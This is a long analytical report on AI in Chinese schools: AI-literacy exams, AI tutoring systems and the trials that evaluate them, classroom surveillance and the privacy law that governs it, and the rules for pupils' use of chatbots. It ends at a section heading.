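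Accounts of Gansu's policies leave out those details, which determine how much the plans matter. People's Daily described the province's 2025–2030 plan for AI in schools as covering regular teaching research and evaluation, but did not mention an entrance exam. China Education Daily's report on the broader plan for 2026 to 2030 mentioned pupils' files, contests and inspections, but no exam. AI literacy could affect admissions through the files alone, which would be a much weaker measure than a scored exam.

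A subject can also belong to the zhongkao without adding any marks to a pupil's total. The education bureau of Yinchuan, Ningxia's capital, (2024) set out how the city would examine music, art, calligraphy and practical activities that year. In music, each school ran its own test, marked out of 100. Pupils could earn 40 marks for singing a textbook song from memory, 30 for sight-singing a short tune the teacher had made up, and 30 for a performance of their choice. Anyone above 60 passed, and the record showed only pass or fail.

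If Ningxia treats AI in the same way, most pupils will need only a modest effort to pass. If AI counts for even five marks of the total, families will care a great deal, because many pupils finish within a few marks of the cut-off for a popular school. The phrase "AI in the entrance exam" covers both arrangements, even though they would put very different pressure on pupils.

Gansu's timetable is also a problem. Pupils normally sit the zhongkao in June, but the province's eight-lesson minimum starts only in autumn 2027, so an exam in June 2027 would test pupils who had not been guaranteed any AI lessons. Some schools already teach AI within IT and science, which would give their pupils an advantage unrelated to ability or effort. Waiting until 2030 would be fairer, since pupils who start junior high in autumn 2027 will by then have had three years of guaranteed lessons.

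### Exams and rote learning

The practical case for exams is strong. If AI isn't tested, teachers who are short of time before the zhongkao will use the AI lesson for maths revision, and few parents will object. An exam would protect the lesson and give head teachers a reason to find a capable teacher. It would also make it harder for schools to satisfy the rules by relabelling old IT lessons, because pupils taught that way would do badly.

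An official in the ministry's basic education department warned against turning the Literacy Framework into new exam-oriented criteria that would add to pupils' workload, according to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026). The official asked schools to judge both how pupils work and what they produce. The warning came two weeks after Reuters reported that Ningxia and Gansu planned to use scored papers. If they go ahead, they will be doing roughly what the official warned against.

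The more serious concern is that an exam would change how AI is taught. Reuters found that many educators are trying to introduce AI without reinforcing the rote learning that policymakers want to leave behind. A test of facts about AI would encourage rote learning, because pupils could get the mark by memorising that "supervised learning uses labelled data" without ever having labelled any data themselves.

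Yinchuan's music test shows that some exam tasks reward memory more than others. The textbook songs come from a list of 14, which pupils can learn in advance, but the teacher writes the sight-singing tune just before the test, so nobody can memorise it. An AI exam could also use unfamiliar material by giving pupils a new set of pictures and a program that fails on some of them, then asking them to find out why. Pupils would still practise for the exam, but they would do it by investigating faulty programs, which is what the lessons are for.

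Multiple-choice papers are easier for examiners to manage than practical tasks. If each practical task took ten minutes to mark, 100,000 pupils would need nearly 17,000 hours of marking, while a computer could mark the same number of multiple-choice papers almost at once. Parents are also less likely to dispute a multiple-choice mark than a teacher's view of a child's reasoning, which matters in an exam that decides school places. A province that sets out to test practical skills could easily end up with a short multiple-choice test on definitions.

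Practical tasks can also be unfair, because a test that relies on one chatbot or programming platform partly measures who has used it before. AI-SLI argues that no one should use an AI literacy test for high-stakes decisions until its developers have checked for this. One check compares pupils from different groups who have the same overall score. If rural pupils do much worse than equally able city pupils on a particular question, it may depend on experience that only the city pupils have had, and the examiners should rewrite or drop it.

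A pass-or-fail practical exam, with national sampling to measure literacy, seems the best compromise. Schools would have to teach the subject, but pupils would gain nothing from cramming for the last few marks. The weak point is the marking. In Yinchuan's music exam each school tested its own pupils, and a school that did the same for AI would have an incentive to pass them all. Examiners from other schools would make the results more believable, but Gansu and Ningxia would have to find people who understand AI well enough to judge the work, when many schools are still looking for someone to teach it.

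## AI systems that teach other subjects

Chinese schools also use AI to teach subjects such as maths, English and physics. The 2030 target doesn't require this, but rural schools that lack qualified teachers have a strong reason to try it.

### How an AI tutor works

A fully equipped AI tutor has two main parts. One estimates what each pupil knows and selects what she should do next. The other is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which writes explanations and replies to the pupil. Older rule-based tutors chose their replies from a script, while a language model can respond to a child's particular question, according to *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, by the American think tank Brookings.

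An AI tutor teaching a seventh-grader to solve equations such as 3(x − 2) = 12 first has to find out what she already knows. It might set her a whole equation and, if she gets it wrong, move back to simpler questions on brackets. It can also use records the school already has. At Beijing No. 13 Secondary School, an AI agent analysed weeks of classroom participation, homework and quiz results before a maths lesson, according to Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026). Within minutes it produced sets of questions for pupils at different levels, which teachers checked and edited. Working out what each pupil knows is harder at the No. 9 Primary School in Shenyang's Hunnan District, where Xinhua found classrooms sharing a handful of tablets, because the software collects little of each child's work.

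The tutor then picks a lesson from its library or writes a new one, and sets a question. If the pupil gets stuck, a good tutor gives her a hint, such as asking what she could divide both sides by, and lets her work out that x is 6. Language models readily give away the answer unless their designers prevent it. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told their chatbot to hold back answers until a pupil had shown substantial effort. They also disabled copying and pasting to keep pupils on the platform.

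After each question, an AI tutor updates its estimate of what the pupil knows, chooses the next task and adds the result to a report for the teacher. *太智能了！智羚AI落地课堂* (Yangtse Evening Post, 2026) reports that one such system, from the publisher Phoenix, runs in more than 150 schools in Jiangsu province. A machine marks a class's homework in ten minutes, and the software lists weak points for the class and for each child, then sets practice on them. If 30 of 40 pupils can't multiply out brackets, the teacher should probably teach the topic again, but if only four can't, she can sit with those four. The article is promotional. It credits the system with a rise of more than 35% in the accuracy of pupils' corrections, but describes no comparison group.

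### One update of the estimate

Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s, is the simplest example of how tutoring software updates its estimate of what a pupil knows. It treats a skill as either learned or not learned, and tracks the probability that the pupil has learned it.

Suppose the tutor starts with a 40% probability that the seventh-grader can solve equations with brackets. Its designers assume that pupils who have the skill get 10% of questions wrong, and that pupils who lack it get 20% right by luck. Among 100 pupils like her, 36 of the 40 who have the skill would answer correctly, as would 12 of the 60 who lack it. Pupils with the skill would therefore give 36 of the 48 correct answers, so if she answers correctly, the probability rises to 75%.

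She may also have learned something from the question itself. If the designers assume that a pupil without the skill has a 20% chance of learning it from each question, the tutor adds a fifth of the remaining 25%, raising its estimate from 75% to 80%. A second correct answer would raise it to about 96%, and many tutors would then move on. If her first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen from 40% to about 26%.

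The method's weakness is that it uses little information. A correct answer after three hints counts the same as one that took ten seconds, unless the designers add a rule for hints. The problem was worse in the Python course that Chung and colleagues ran. Pupils rarely got a program to work the first time, often because of a typing mistake, so the simple model would have rated them all as having learned nothing.

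Chung and colleagues therefore used a language model to estimate how many serious attempts a pupil had made and how good her questions to the chatbot were. A pupil who asks "What does this variable represent?" is probably learning more than one who writes "tell me the answer". Their program used these signals to estimate each pupil's starting level, likely ceiling and speed of learning. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and chose the next difficulty level from the most promising one.

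### Qinqing High School in Funan County

Funan County Qinqing High School, in rural Anhui, has 4,000 pupils, most of them children of migrant workers. In *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, its headmaster, Yang Tianliang, says they learn core subjects through AI-generated lessons. Each pupil follows a personalised class on a tablet, and when pupils struggle, AI agents ask them questions instead of giving answers. The school uses models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to produce text, pictures, videos and interactive lessons. Yang has also introduced small-group projects so that pupils interact more with one another.

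He turned to AI because qualified teachers are scarce. An AI agent doesn't get tired, he said, and "it never makes a student feel stupid for asking a basic question". He estimated that at least 200 other Chinese schools were trying similar systems.

Yang credits the approach with helping to raise the share of pupils admitted to university from below 60% to 90% in recent years. Reuters could not verify the figures, and even if they are right, they don't show how much the AI contributed. The rate depends on whether the school counts three-year vocational colleges as universities, and whether it includes pupils who left before the gaokao. A school with a growing reputation may also attract pupils with better zhongkao scores, who would have done well anyway. ByteDance launched its chatbot, Doubao, only in August 2023, so the pupils who took the gaokao in June 2026 were the first who could have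 used it throughout senior high.

To work out how much of Qinqing's 30-percentage-point rise in admissions came from the AI, researchers would need to follow everyone who entered the school in a given year and compare them with pupils who had the same zhongkao scores at similar Anhui schools without AI lessons. They would have to subtract any rise at those schools over the same period, and the group projects might account for some of the remainder. Gaokao scores would be a better measure than admissions, because the number of university places changes from year to year.

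The result would also depend on what the AI replaced. In a school with no physics teacher, a decent AI lesson would replace a poor lesson or none at all. In a good Beijing school, the same lesson would replace one from a trained physicist, and could easily be worse. Success in Funan would therefore be a reason to use AI lessons in other schools without enough teachers, but not in every school.

### Trials in schools

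*Learning with Machines* (Chen 2026) describes a trial that comes much closer to providing the comparison Funan lacks. Researchers from Georgia State and Fudan universities randomly assigned 880 ninth-graders in eight rural schools either to daily two-hour sessions with Doubao on tablets or to their usual evening self-study. In each session, pupils took a short test, got feedback, practised on problems that adapted to their performance, read a summary and took another test. The sessions ran for several weeks before the June 2026 zhongkao, and the main outcome is the pupils' scores in that exam.

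The trial's registration contains no results yet. Pupils with the tablets also had a fixed routine, research staff in the room and small rewards for finishing, while the others worked alone with a teacher available for questions. The results will therefore show the combined effect of the tablets and these other differences. A gain would be good news for schools with long evening study periods, but wouldn't show that AI can replace daytime lessons. The researchers registered the trial in July, after the sessions had ended, which gives less protection against choosing outcomes that look favourable than registering it in advance.

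Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a review of 747 randomised education trials in which the median effect was 0.10, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

By that standard, the tutor that Chung and colleagues built did fairly well. From January to June 2025 they ran their Python course in ten high schools in Taipei, where all pupils had the same lessons and chatbot. Half got problems that the program chose for them, and half got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those with the chosen problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. Chung and colleagues equate this to as much as six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".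 Because every pupil had the chatbot, the trial measured the effect of choosing problems for each pupil but not the effect of the chatbot itself.

The effect of an AI tutor may also depend on the pupil. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two five-week trials in high-school physics. In the first, with 121 pupils, low achievers who had to use AI-generated hints gained 0.67 standard deviations. High achievers made no significant gain, and their ability to manage their own learning fell by 0.48. In the second, 266 pupils could decide when to ask for help. High achievers gained 0.38, while lower achievers became less independent. The groups were small, and the large effects would probably shrink in a bigger trial. Still, the results are a reason not to give a whole class the same tutor with the same settings.

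The largest trial in rural China found that software that adapts to each child did not significantly improve achievement. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI to the Test*, divided 315 primary school classes with 8,647 pupils into three groups. One used the adaptive software, another used software that didn't adapt, and the third did other educational activities. The trial was precise enough to rule out anything more than a trivial gain from the adaptive software. Pupils in the middle third may have done worse with it than with the non-adaptive software.

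According to its matching registration, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech* (Loyalka, 2021), that trial ran from April to June 2021, before today's chatbots existed, and its main outcome was maths achievement. It is therefore weak evidence about Funan's talking tutors, but good evidence that calling a product "personalised" doesn't guarantee learning. Chung and colleagues would say that older software had too little information about each pupil to adapt well. Their own result fits that explanation, but their pupils were also older, had five months, and were working for a certificate that counted towards college applications.

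Earlier Chinese trials were more encouraging, partly because the software often came with extra study time. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports a gain of 0.17 standard deviations in maths from two compulsory 40-minute computer sessions a week. But *Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech* (Ma, Fairlie and colleagues, 2024), which tried to separate the effect of the technology from that of the extra time and support, found no effect on maths for pupils as a whole, only a gain for boys. *Computer Technology in Education*, which pooled trials from three provinces, found that programmes worked better outside school hours than when they replaced other school activities. This casts doubt on Funan's use of AI for core lessons, unless the lessons it replaced were very weak.

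*When adaptive learning is effective learning* compared Squirrel AI, a commercial tutor and one of China's first adaptive systems, with expert teachers. Eighth-graders in two provinces who used it improved more in maths than pupils whom the teachers taught in small groups or whole classes.

The most hopeful precedent for poor counties is a state programme that used no AI and sent lectures by China's best teachers to more than 100 million rural pupils by satellite. *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students’ Long-Term Development* (Bianchi, Lu and Song, 2021) found that pupils the programme reached did better at school and at work for at least ten years. The study looked at the government's rollout rather than a randomised trial, but it suggests that teaching on a screen can help a great deal where good teachers are missing. Every pupil got the same lectures, so the benefit came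 from better teaching rather than personalisation.

Trials in other countries show that current AI tutors can match human tutors in favourable conditions. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi studied 165 pupils who had maths tutoring by chat at five British secondary schools. Pupils with an AI tutor did at least as well as those with human tutors, but a human tutor checked all the AI's messages before pupils saw them and changed nearly a quarter by more than a character or two. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors working alone matched human tutors in one-hour sessions for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants.

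Results are weaker when schools provide an AI tutor but leave pupils to decide whether to use it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 schools in Tennessee for two years and found that practice with Khanmigo, an AI tutor, produced gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. The same practice platform achieves about as much without AI. The typical pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Chinese schools could get pupils to use a tutor more often, since many hold supervised study in the evening, but supervisors would find it harder to make pupils think about the tutor's questions.

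### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea planned a faster rollout than any of this evidence justified. In March 2025 its education ministry introduced AI textbooks for maths, English and computing in several grades. They were meant to adjust exercises to each pupil and show teachers who was falling behind. The ministry had planned to make them compulsory, but teachers, parents and politicians objected, so it let schools choose for the first year. About a third signed up. On 4 August the National Assembly reclassified them from official textbooks to supplementary material. Schools could still use them, but publishers lost the guaranteed market they had invested for.

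The ministry had left little time to test the books or train teachers. Teachers complained of technical faults and extra work, and parents worried about screen time and children's data. The policy also depended on President Yoon Suk Yeol's administration, which had promoted the books. After he was removed from office, his opponents, who already controlled the legislature, won the presidency.

Several of these conditions hold in China. Many teachers have had little training, the tools are changing quickly, and officials are promoting them before good trials have produced results. Poor internet connections and shared tablets would cause at least as much trouble in a mountain county as they did in Korea.

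China differs most in how it introduces the tools and who can stop them. Beijing has not ordered every school to switch to AI textbooks on the same date, so a bad product in one county won't necessarily affect others. But no opposition party can vote down a national programme, and teachers can't organise independent unions against it. This makes a Chinese programme less likely to collapse after five months, but it also means a poor one could last much longer.

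### Learning companions and state models

The 2026 Action Plan commits the government to much more AI in teaching. China's Ministry of Education and the four other national bodies want developers to create "intelligent learning companions" to help pupils with their own study. They also want digital records for each student, which software would use to continually adjust the student's path through a subject. They want more of this technology in rural schools and in the central and western regions, partly to promote standard Chinese. These plans rely heavily on personalisation, which made no difference in the 2021 trial in rural primary schools.

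The state plans education models for different school stages. A model for primary pupils could use simpler language than one for senior high and stay closer to the primary syllabus. The five bodies plan national collections of training text on school subjects, scientific research and political education. They want the models to have stronger reasoning, security, ethics and "value alignment", which here means giving answers that fit officially approved values. Reviewers are to check that the models' output is "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good".

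Shared models could help poor counties, which can't test whether a commercial tutor teaches fractions correctly. But a national model that explains negative numbers badly could confuse millions of children, rather than the few thousand who use one county's tutor. The five bodies call for scientific assessment of how technology affects education, but they don't require proof that a model helps pupils learn more before schools use it.

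The Action Plan also orders AI models for "ideological and political education", the teaching of Party doctrine and civic values that runs through Chinese schooling. It aims to make this education "immersive" and "available at all times". A pupil can check a maths answer herself, but the authorities decide which answers are correct in political education. A tutor that estimates what she has mastered from her questions and replies would also build a record of her opinions, and the plan does not specify who could read it.

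Such a model also fits badly with the Curriculum Guide's goal of teaching pupils to judge AI output. A teacher could use a political-education model to teach this skill by asking pupils what it leaves out and who chose its training text. Few teachers are likely to risk doing so, and pupils may learn to question the dates a chatbot gives in history lessons but accept its account of politics.

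## AI that monitors classrooms and pupils

Using AI to monitor classrooms and pupils is separate from teaching pupils about AI. AI tutors record what pupils type and which questions they get wrong. Several provincial plans go further, with cameras that analyse faces and behaviour, software that assesses lessons, and systems that look for signs of illness or distress.

### What provinces plan and what schools already use

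*Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* covers four places, and Reuters chose its verbs carefully for each.

| Place | System | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guizhou | Facial recognition and behaviour analysis in classrooms | Under way, but Reuters gave no school or number of classrooms |
| Yunnan | AI recording and analysis of lessons in 14,000 classrooms | Planned |
| Shanghai | Monitoring of mental and physical health | Under way, but Reuters gave no scale |
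| Beijing | AI in pupils' health monitoring | Planned |

If each Yunnan classroom holds 40 pupils, the project would film about 560,000 children. Five provincial departments issued Yunnan's "AI + Education" plan in August 2026, but Kunming Daily's summary of it, *云南全学段普及人工智能通识教育* (2026), doesn't mention classroom recording. The number of classrooms may come from a part of the plan the newspaper left out, or from a separate project.

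Schools in other provinces collect detailed data on pupils, often without cameras. At Chongqing No. 8 Secondary School, pupils write with digital pens that upload their strokes to the cloud, Xinhua reported in *“AI+教育”，如何“加”出未来* (2026). The software uses the strokes and the pauses between them to build a profile of how each pupil thinks. A primary school in the same city measures the height and take-off angle of a child's standing long jump and keeps a digital sports record. Shijiazhuang No. 1 High School, in the northern province of Hebei, adds more than a million items of pupil data to its system each year, according to Hebei Daily's *AI进课堂，带来哪些新变化* (2026). The school's Party secretary praised the system for collecting data without pupils noticing.

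Claims that schools read pupils' emotions are harder to confirm. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* checked three schools that Alibaba's cloud business had praised in a 2025 white paper:

- At Guanggu No. 9 Primary School in Wuhan, pupils do seem to stand in front of a machine that analyses their expressions, though only from time to time.
- At Zhongguancun No. 3 Primary School in Beijing, Alibaba described monitoring of emotional states, but ChinaTalk found no news coverage of profiles built from pupils' faces or bodies. An official collection of AI cases in Beijing schools, *北京市基础教育领域人工智能应用典型案例集* (2025), lists the school for data-driven teaching.
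- At Shuanglin Primary School in Chengdu, cameras supposedly score attention and participation. ChinaTalk found no second source.

Government documents can also make monitoring look more advanced than it is. In Shenzhen, *校园 AI 智能安全监测管理方案*, which is on the Longgang district government's website, proposes AI cameras, face-scanning gates and a single management platform for four schools. Its stated purpose is to protect and manage pupils with sporting talent, which is a narrow reason to monitor a campus round the clock. The proposal doesn't show that the schools have installed any of this.

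### From the camera to the report

Suppose a camera above the board films a class of 40. Software finds each pupil's head and body and locates points such as the eyes, shoulders and wrists. A program trained on labelled pictures, much like one that sorts cats from dogs, then uses those points to identify behaviours such as writing, raising a hand or lying on the desk. Finally, the system counts how many pupils are doing each thing. If 32 of the 40 have their heads up, the class has a "heads-up rate" of 80%.

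Caixin reported in *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) that several Chinese universities record the "head-up rate", along with attendance and how full the front rows are. Because the rate measures posture rather than attention, it counts students who face the board without listening and misses those who are looking down to take notes.

Systems that assess the teacher use similar equipment. At Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, software analyses images, speech and text from recorded lessons, including what the teacher writes on the board, according to Peking University's *Sun Yat-sen University’s AI-powered Classroom Teaching Evaluation Reform System*. Teachers and administrators receive its feedback.

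One common method in Chinese lesson research samples a lesson at regular intervals and labels each sample as teacher activity or pupil activity. Sampling every 30 seconds gives 80 samples in a 40-minute lesson. If the teacher is talking or demonstrating in 60 of them, the teacher's share is 75%, which is above the usual 70% cut-off for a "lecture" lesson. The method also counts how often activity switches between teacher and class, to distinguish a dialogue from one long block of talk and another of silent practice. A teacher can learn from the result that she talks more than she realised, but not whether her explanation was good, because a brilliant account of negative numbers and a dull reading of slides may get the same score.

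The system can calculate the heads-up rate and the teacher's share without identifying anyone. To follow an individual pupil, it must also match each face to a stored photograph, or each seat to a seating plan, and save the results from one lesson to the next. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts the two uses under separate headings in its standard for AI classrooms, one for a "portrait of learning status in class" and another for analysis of the teaching afterwards.

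A school can quite easily move from using cameras to give teachers feedback to using them to identify pupils. The cameras already film the pupils, and adding names may take only new software. Parents who accept lesson recording therefore need to know whether the system identifies children, as well as what the school says the cameras are for.

Gansu's plan is clearly about teachers. China Education Daily reported that the province intends to run an online "intelligent diagnosis" of classroom teaching for more than 10,000 young teachers a year. Even crude feedback could be useful to a new teacher in a village school with no experienced colleague to watch her lessons. It would be less useful if her head teacher used the same numbers to rate her, because she could raise her scores by asking more questions, however pointless.

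### False alarms in a class of 40

Even an accurate detector of inattention can wrongly flag many pupils when most of the class is paying attention. Suppose 4 pupils in a class of 40 are inattentive, and the detector is right 90% of the time about both attentive and inattentive pupils. On average, it correctly flags 3.6 of the 4 inattentive pupils and wrongly flags 3.6 of the 36 attentive ones. The teacher sees about seven names, and about half belong to pupils who were paying attention.

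The share of wrong flags rises as more pupils pay attention. If only two pupils are inattentive, the detector flags on average 1.8 of them and 3.8 of the attentive pupils, so about two-thirds of the flags are wrong. Repeated scans would help with random mistakes, but many mistakes won't be random. For example, a pupil who always looks down to take notes will get a poor score in every lesson.

The same detector is much better at describing the whole class. It flags an average of 7.2 of 40 pupils, or 18%, when 10% are inattentive. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for this by subtracting the 10% false-alarm rate from 18% and dividing the result by 0.8, the difference between the detector's flagging rates for inattentive pupils (90%) and attentive ones (10%). This gives the true share of 10%. No such correction can show which of the seven or so pupils were flagged wrongly. This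 is a good reason to use the technology, if at all, for feedback on lessons rather than judgements about children.

The same arithmetic applies to screening for mental illness, where the stakes are higher. In a school of 800 where 20 pupils have a serious problem, a detector with 90% accuracy would find 18 of them and wrongly flag 78 others. According to Alibaba, the machine at Guanggu No. 9 assessed more than 800 pupils and flagged 15 with unhealthy mood swings and 3 with serious psychological problems. The system may have flagged so few because it is cautious, but a cautious system also misses more children. Someone would have to assess a sample of the pupils it didn't flag to estimate how many it missed.

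### Digital records in the 2026 Action Plan

In the 2026 Action Plan, China's Ministry of Education and four other national bodies provide for several kinds of monitoring. They want to help teachers improve by using software to analyse "classroom teaching behavior". They also want "student user profiles" built from large amounts of data and from pupils' smart devices, so that schools can match learning materials to each child. The digital records that guide AI tutors are part of the same effort.

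These records could cover more than pupils' marks. The five bodies want to explore tools that evaluate the whole course of a pupil's learning, as well as moral, physical and aesthetic education and practical work. They also call for efficient analysis of "massive multimodal monitoring data", meaning several types of data such as video and sound, to give schools real-time warnings of safety risks. They plan a data network across departments and regions, but do not say that individual pupils' records will pass through it.

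The Plan is much less specific about protection. The five bodies call for graded security standards, technical monitoring and emergency procedures to prevent leaks of private information. The Plan lists these leaks alongside fraud, academic misconduct and excessive exam competition. It sets no limit on how long a school may keep a profile, and no rules on who may read it or whether it should be transferred to a child's senior high school.

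Preventing leaks would not settle those questions anyway. If a head teacher uses a nine-year-old's poor attention scores to decide which class he joins at 12, the record may have harmed him even though no data has leaked.

### The protests of 2019

Chinese parents and students have objected to such systems before. In late summer 2019, news spread that China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing had installed facial recognition at its gates and in some classrooms, partly to see whether students were listening. After a public outcry, Lei Chaozi, who headed the education ministry's science and technology department, said the government would restrict and manage the technology. He told schools to be very careful with students' personal information.

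A few weeks later, video from a primary school in Jinhua, in the eastern province of Zhejiang, showed children wearing headbands that measured electrical activity at the forehead. A light on each headband changed colour with the child's supposed level of attention, and the scores went to teachers and parents. Many people online compared the devices to a tool for controlling children. The local education authority had the school stop using them.

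The official response did not include a national ban. Seven years later, the ministry is promoting software that analyses classroom activity, and Reuters found that Guizhou is introducing facial recognition. The 2019 protests suggest that publicity can quickly stop a particular product, but this depends on someone filming it, and ceiling cameras attract less attention than glowing headbands.

### What the law requires

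The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives China binding rules on such monitoring, which it lacked in 2019. The law treats all personal data on children under 14 as sensitive. Anyone processing it must get consent from a parent or guardian and adopt special rules for handling it. Data on faces and other physical features is sensitive at any age, so a school that collects it needs a specific purpose, a real need and normally separate consent, rather than a line in a general enrolment form.

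The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security added rules on facial recognition, which took effect in June 2025. Organisations may not make face scans the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. A school with a face-scanning gate should therefore let pupils use a card instead. The rules also repeat the requirement that a guardian consent for children under 14, and they require organisations to assess the effects of facial recognition before they start using it.

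These rules mainly concern identifying people. A system that counts raised heads without identifying the pupils may not be covered, even if a teacher could easily add the names from a seating plan. The European Union is stricter about AI that infers emotions, which it bans in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

ChinaTalk overlooks the 2021 law when it describes the legal protection as little more than voluntary standards, but it makes a stronger case about what happens in practice. Schools routinely press parents to sign away broad powers over their children's data, so consent may mean little. The education ministry's 2025 standard on student data lets guardians withdraw consent and ask for deletion, but it is only a recommendation and sets no maximum period for keeping data. ChinaTalk also cites a 2024 report in a journal under the ministry's supervision, which found that at least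 63% of school pupils had received spam calls because of data leaks.

A dispute at Nanjing University in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to learn what a monitoring system does. Online posts alleged that the university was using AI to count raised heads and adjusting students' marks based on the count. On 4 November the university denied any link to marks and said it did not collect facial data without authorisation. It added that it "no longer" counted the heads-up rate, which implies that it once did.

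In *“智慧教室”会侵犯学生隐私？* (2026), the state's platform for refuting education rumours praised the university's openness and traced one widely shared screenshot to an online teaching inspection at another of the university's campuses in May. It also warned that people mistake technical options in a tender for functions that a school has switched on. The warning is fair but not entirely reassuring to parents, because a school that has paid for an option can switch it on later.

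### Early help, safety and feedback

Supporters of monitoring can point to real needs. A teacher with 50 pupils will miss some who are in trouble, especially in boarding schools, where parents see little of their children. Stanford researchers cited by ChinaTalk found depression in 17.6% of the rural boarding pupils they surveyed and suicidal tendencies in 8.4%. A camera that detects a child climbing a fence or collapsing on a sports field could bring help within seconds.

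The case for safety monitoring is the strongest of these, because the events are visible and an adult can check an alarm at once. Safety monitoring also doesn't need a profile of each child or a record of how often they look away. The case for attention scores is the weakest, because they measure posture, mislabel many attentive pupils, and give children who know about them a reason to pretend to be interested.

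Mental health monitoring is harder to judge, because missing a child at risk is much worse than embarrassing one who is well. But ChinaTalk points out that the ministry's 2025 white paper on digital education endorses AI screening but gives no guidance on the help that should follow. ChinaTalk also warns that staff could pull pupils out of class for questioning just to meet a target. A school could use a private questionnaire and a trained counsellor instead of filming pupils, and it would need the counsellor even if it bought the camera.

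## Pupils' own use of chatbots: the rules and the effect on learning

Pupils do much of their homework at home, with a phone in reach and without the cameras and attention scores used at school. Peng Gaodi, the 13-year-old app builder at Beijing New Talent Academy, used to call his teacher when he got stuck on a problem at home. "Now I can just ask AI to help me learn better," he said in *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. Another pupil could ask the same chatbot about the same problem, copy the answer and learn nothing. China has rules meant to discourage such copying, but they have little force outside school.

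### What pupils may do at each age

A committee of China's Ministry of Education set out the rules in the Use Guide of May 2025. Primary pupils may not use "open-type" content generation on their own, though their teachers may use it as a classroom aid. Junior high pupils may analyse the logic of AI-generated content "to a moderate extent". Senior high pupils may do exploratory work involving the principles behind the technology.

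A ten-year-old with homework on the history of a local river should therefore not ask a chatbot to write the account, but her teacher could generate one in class and discuss it. A 14-year-old could look for places where the account contradicts itself. If the chatbot described a flood that never happened, a 17-year-old could investigate why.

The committee did not define "open-type" or explain what counts as using a tool independently. It wants younger children to talk to virtual characters in AI picture books, so it evidently accepts some conversation with machines. The rule probably distinguishes children's products that keep to a few topics from general chatbots that will write almost anything. It is less clear whether a seven-year-old may ask Doubao a question with her grandmother sitting beside her.

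The homework rule for pupils in general is softer than some press reports suggest. The committee wrote only that they should "avoid simply copying" AI output, so a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot for an essay and then rewords every sentence could argue that she has complied. The rule is stricter for primary pupils, who, as China Daily reported, are "not allowed" to use open-ended AI tools independently to complete assignments.

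The committee was firmer about exams, where pupils must never use AI to cheat. It also told them not to enter personal information into chatbots and to look in good textbooks or other authoritative sources before asking AI for facts. In work that calls for creativity or a personal view, they should not rely on AI so heavily that they lose their own creativity or point of view.

The rules for teachers are worded more strictly. Teachers may not let AI replace their teaching, use it directly to answer pupils' questions, or enter exam questions or personal data into AI tools. They should also avoid using AI output directly to evaluate pupils or relying too much on software that claims to detect AI writing. The advice on detectors is sensible, because a child whose essay is wrongly flagged has no easy way to prove she wrote it.

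The ban on answering questions with AI is hard to reconcile with the committee's recommendation elsewhere in the Guide that regions lacking teachers use AI "digital teachers" to answer pupils' questions. Both the school and a critic could therefore cite the Guide when arguing over lessons at Qinqing High School in Anhui, where AI agents help pupils who get stuck.

### Enforcement at school and at home

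Local education departments are supposed to keep and update a "whitelist" of generative AI tools that schools may use. Schools supervise how pupils use these tools and set rules for different ages, though the committee warned against "one-size-fits-all" management. Teachers guide pupils and recommend reliable tools. The committee named no penalty for schools, pupils or companies that ignore these requirements.

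A school can use a whitelist to control which programs go on its tablets, but pupils can install Doubao or DeepSeek on their own phones in a minute. Sina's *追踪 2.6 万中学生后发现，使用 AI 会让考试成绩大幅下滑！* (2026) points out that teachers can keep AI out of their lessons but can hardly know how pupils do their homework.

At home, enforcement depends on parents, whom the committee asked to supervise their children and take particular care with the youngest. Many can't, especially in poorer counties, where many parents live away from their children. The committee also allows pupils to confide in an AI assistant about anxiety over schoolwork if teachers and parents guide and supervise them, but teenagers who confide in a chatbot often do so because no adult is listening.

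Chatbot companies can control use at home much more easily than teachers can. A company could ask users' ages and give children a version that offers hints before answers. In the Guide, the committee asked companies to provide suitable products, protect data and avoid applying technology to inappropriate "scenarios or targets", but did not ask them to check users' ages. Whether a nine-year-old follows the rule against using an open-ended chatbot alone therefore depends mostly on her and her family.

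### How many pupils use AI

More than 60% of primary and secondary pupils had used AI by 2025, Sina reports, citing a China Youth and Children Research Center survey with more than 8,000 valid questionnaires. Sun Hongyan, who led a survey that China Daily reported in April 2026, said the share had been below 20% a few years earlier. She had not expected AI to spread so quickly among rural pupils and in the lower primary grades.

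Sina's *13亿人AI时代* (2026) gives a much larger figure of 159 million generative AI users under 19, calculated as 26.4% of a national total of just over 600 million in December 2025. The source is weak because an AI model wrote it and it cites only "public data" for the underlying figures. It also calls all these users minors, although some are 18.

If the total is right, it equals about 85% of the 187 million pupils in compulsory schooling and general senior high. But people under 19 also include vocational pupils, young workers and first-year university students, so the share of schoolchildren must be lower. The total also doesn't show how often they use AI, since a child who tried a chatbot once may be counted the same as one who uses it for all her homework.

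About 80% of older pupils in one ordinary county said they used generative AI by June 2025. They used it most for maths (66%) and English (55%), and their most popular tools included Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen. These figures come from the largest study of how Chinese pupils' own use of chatbots affects their learning.

### The study of 26,811 pupils

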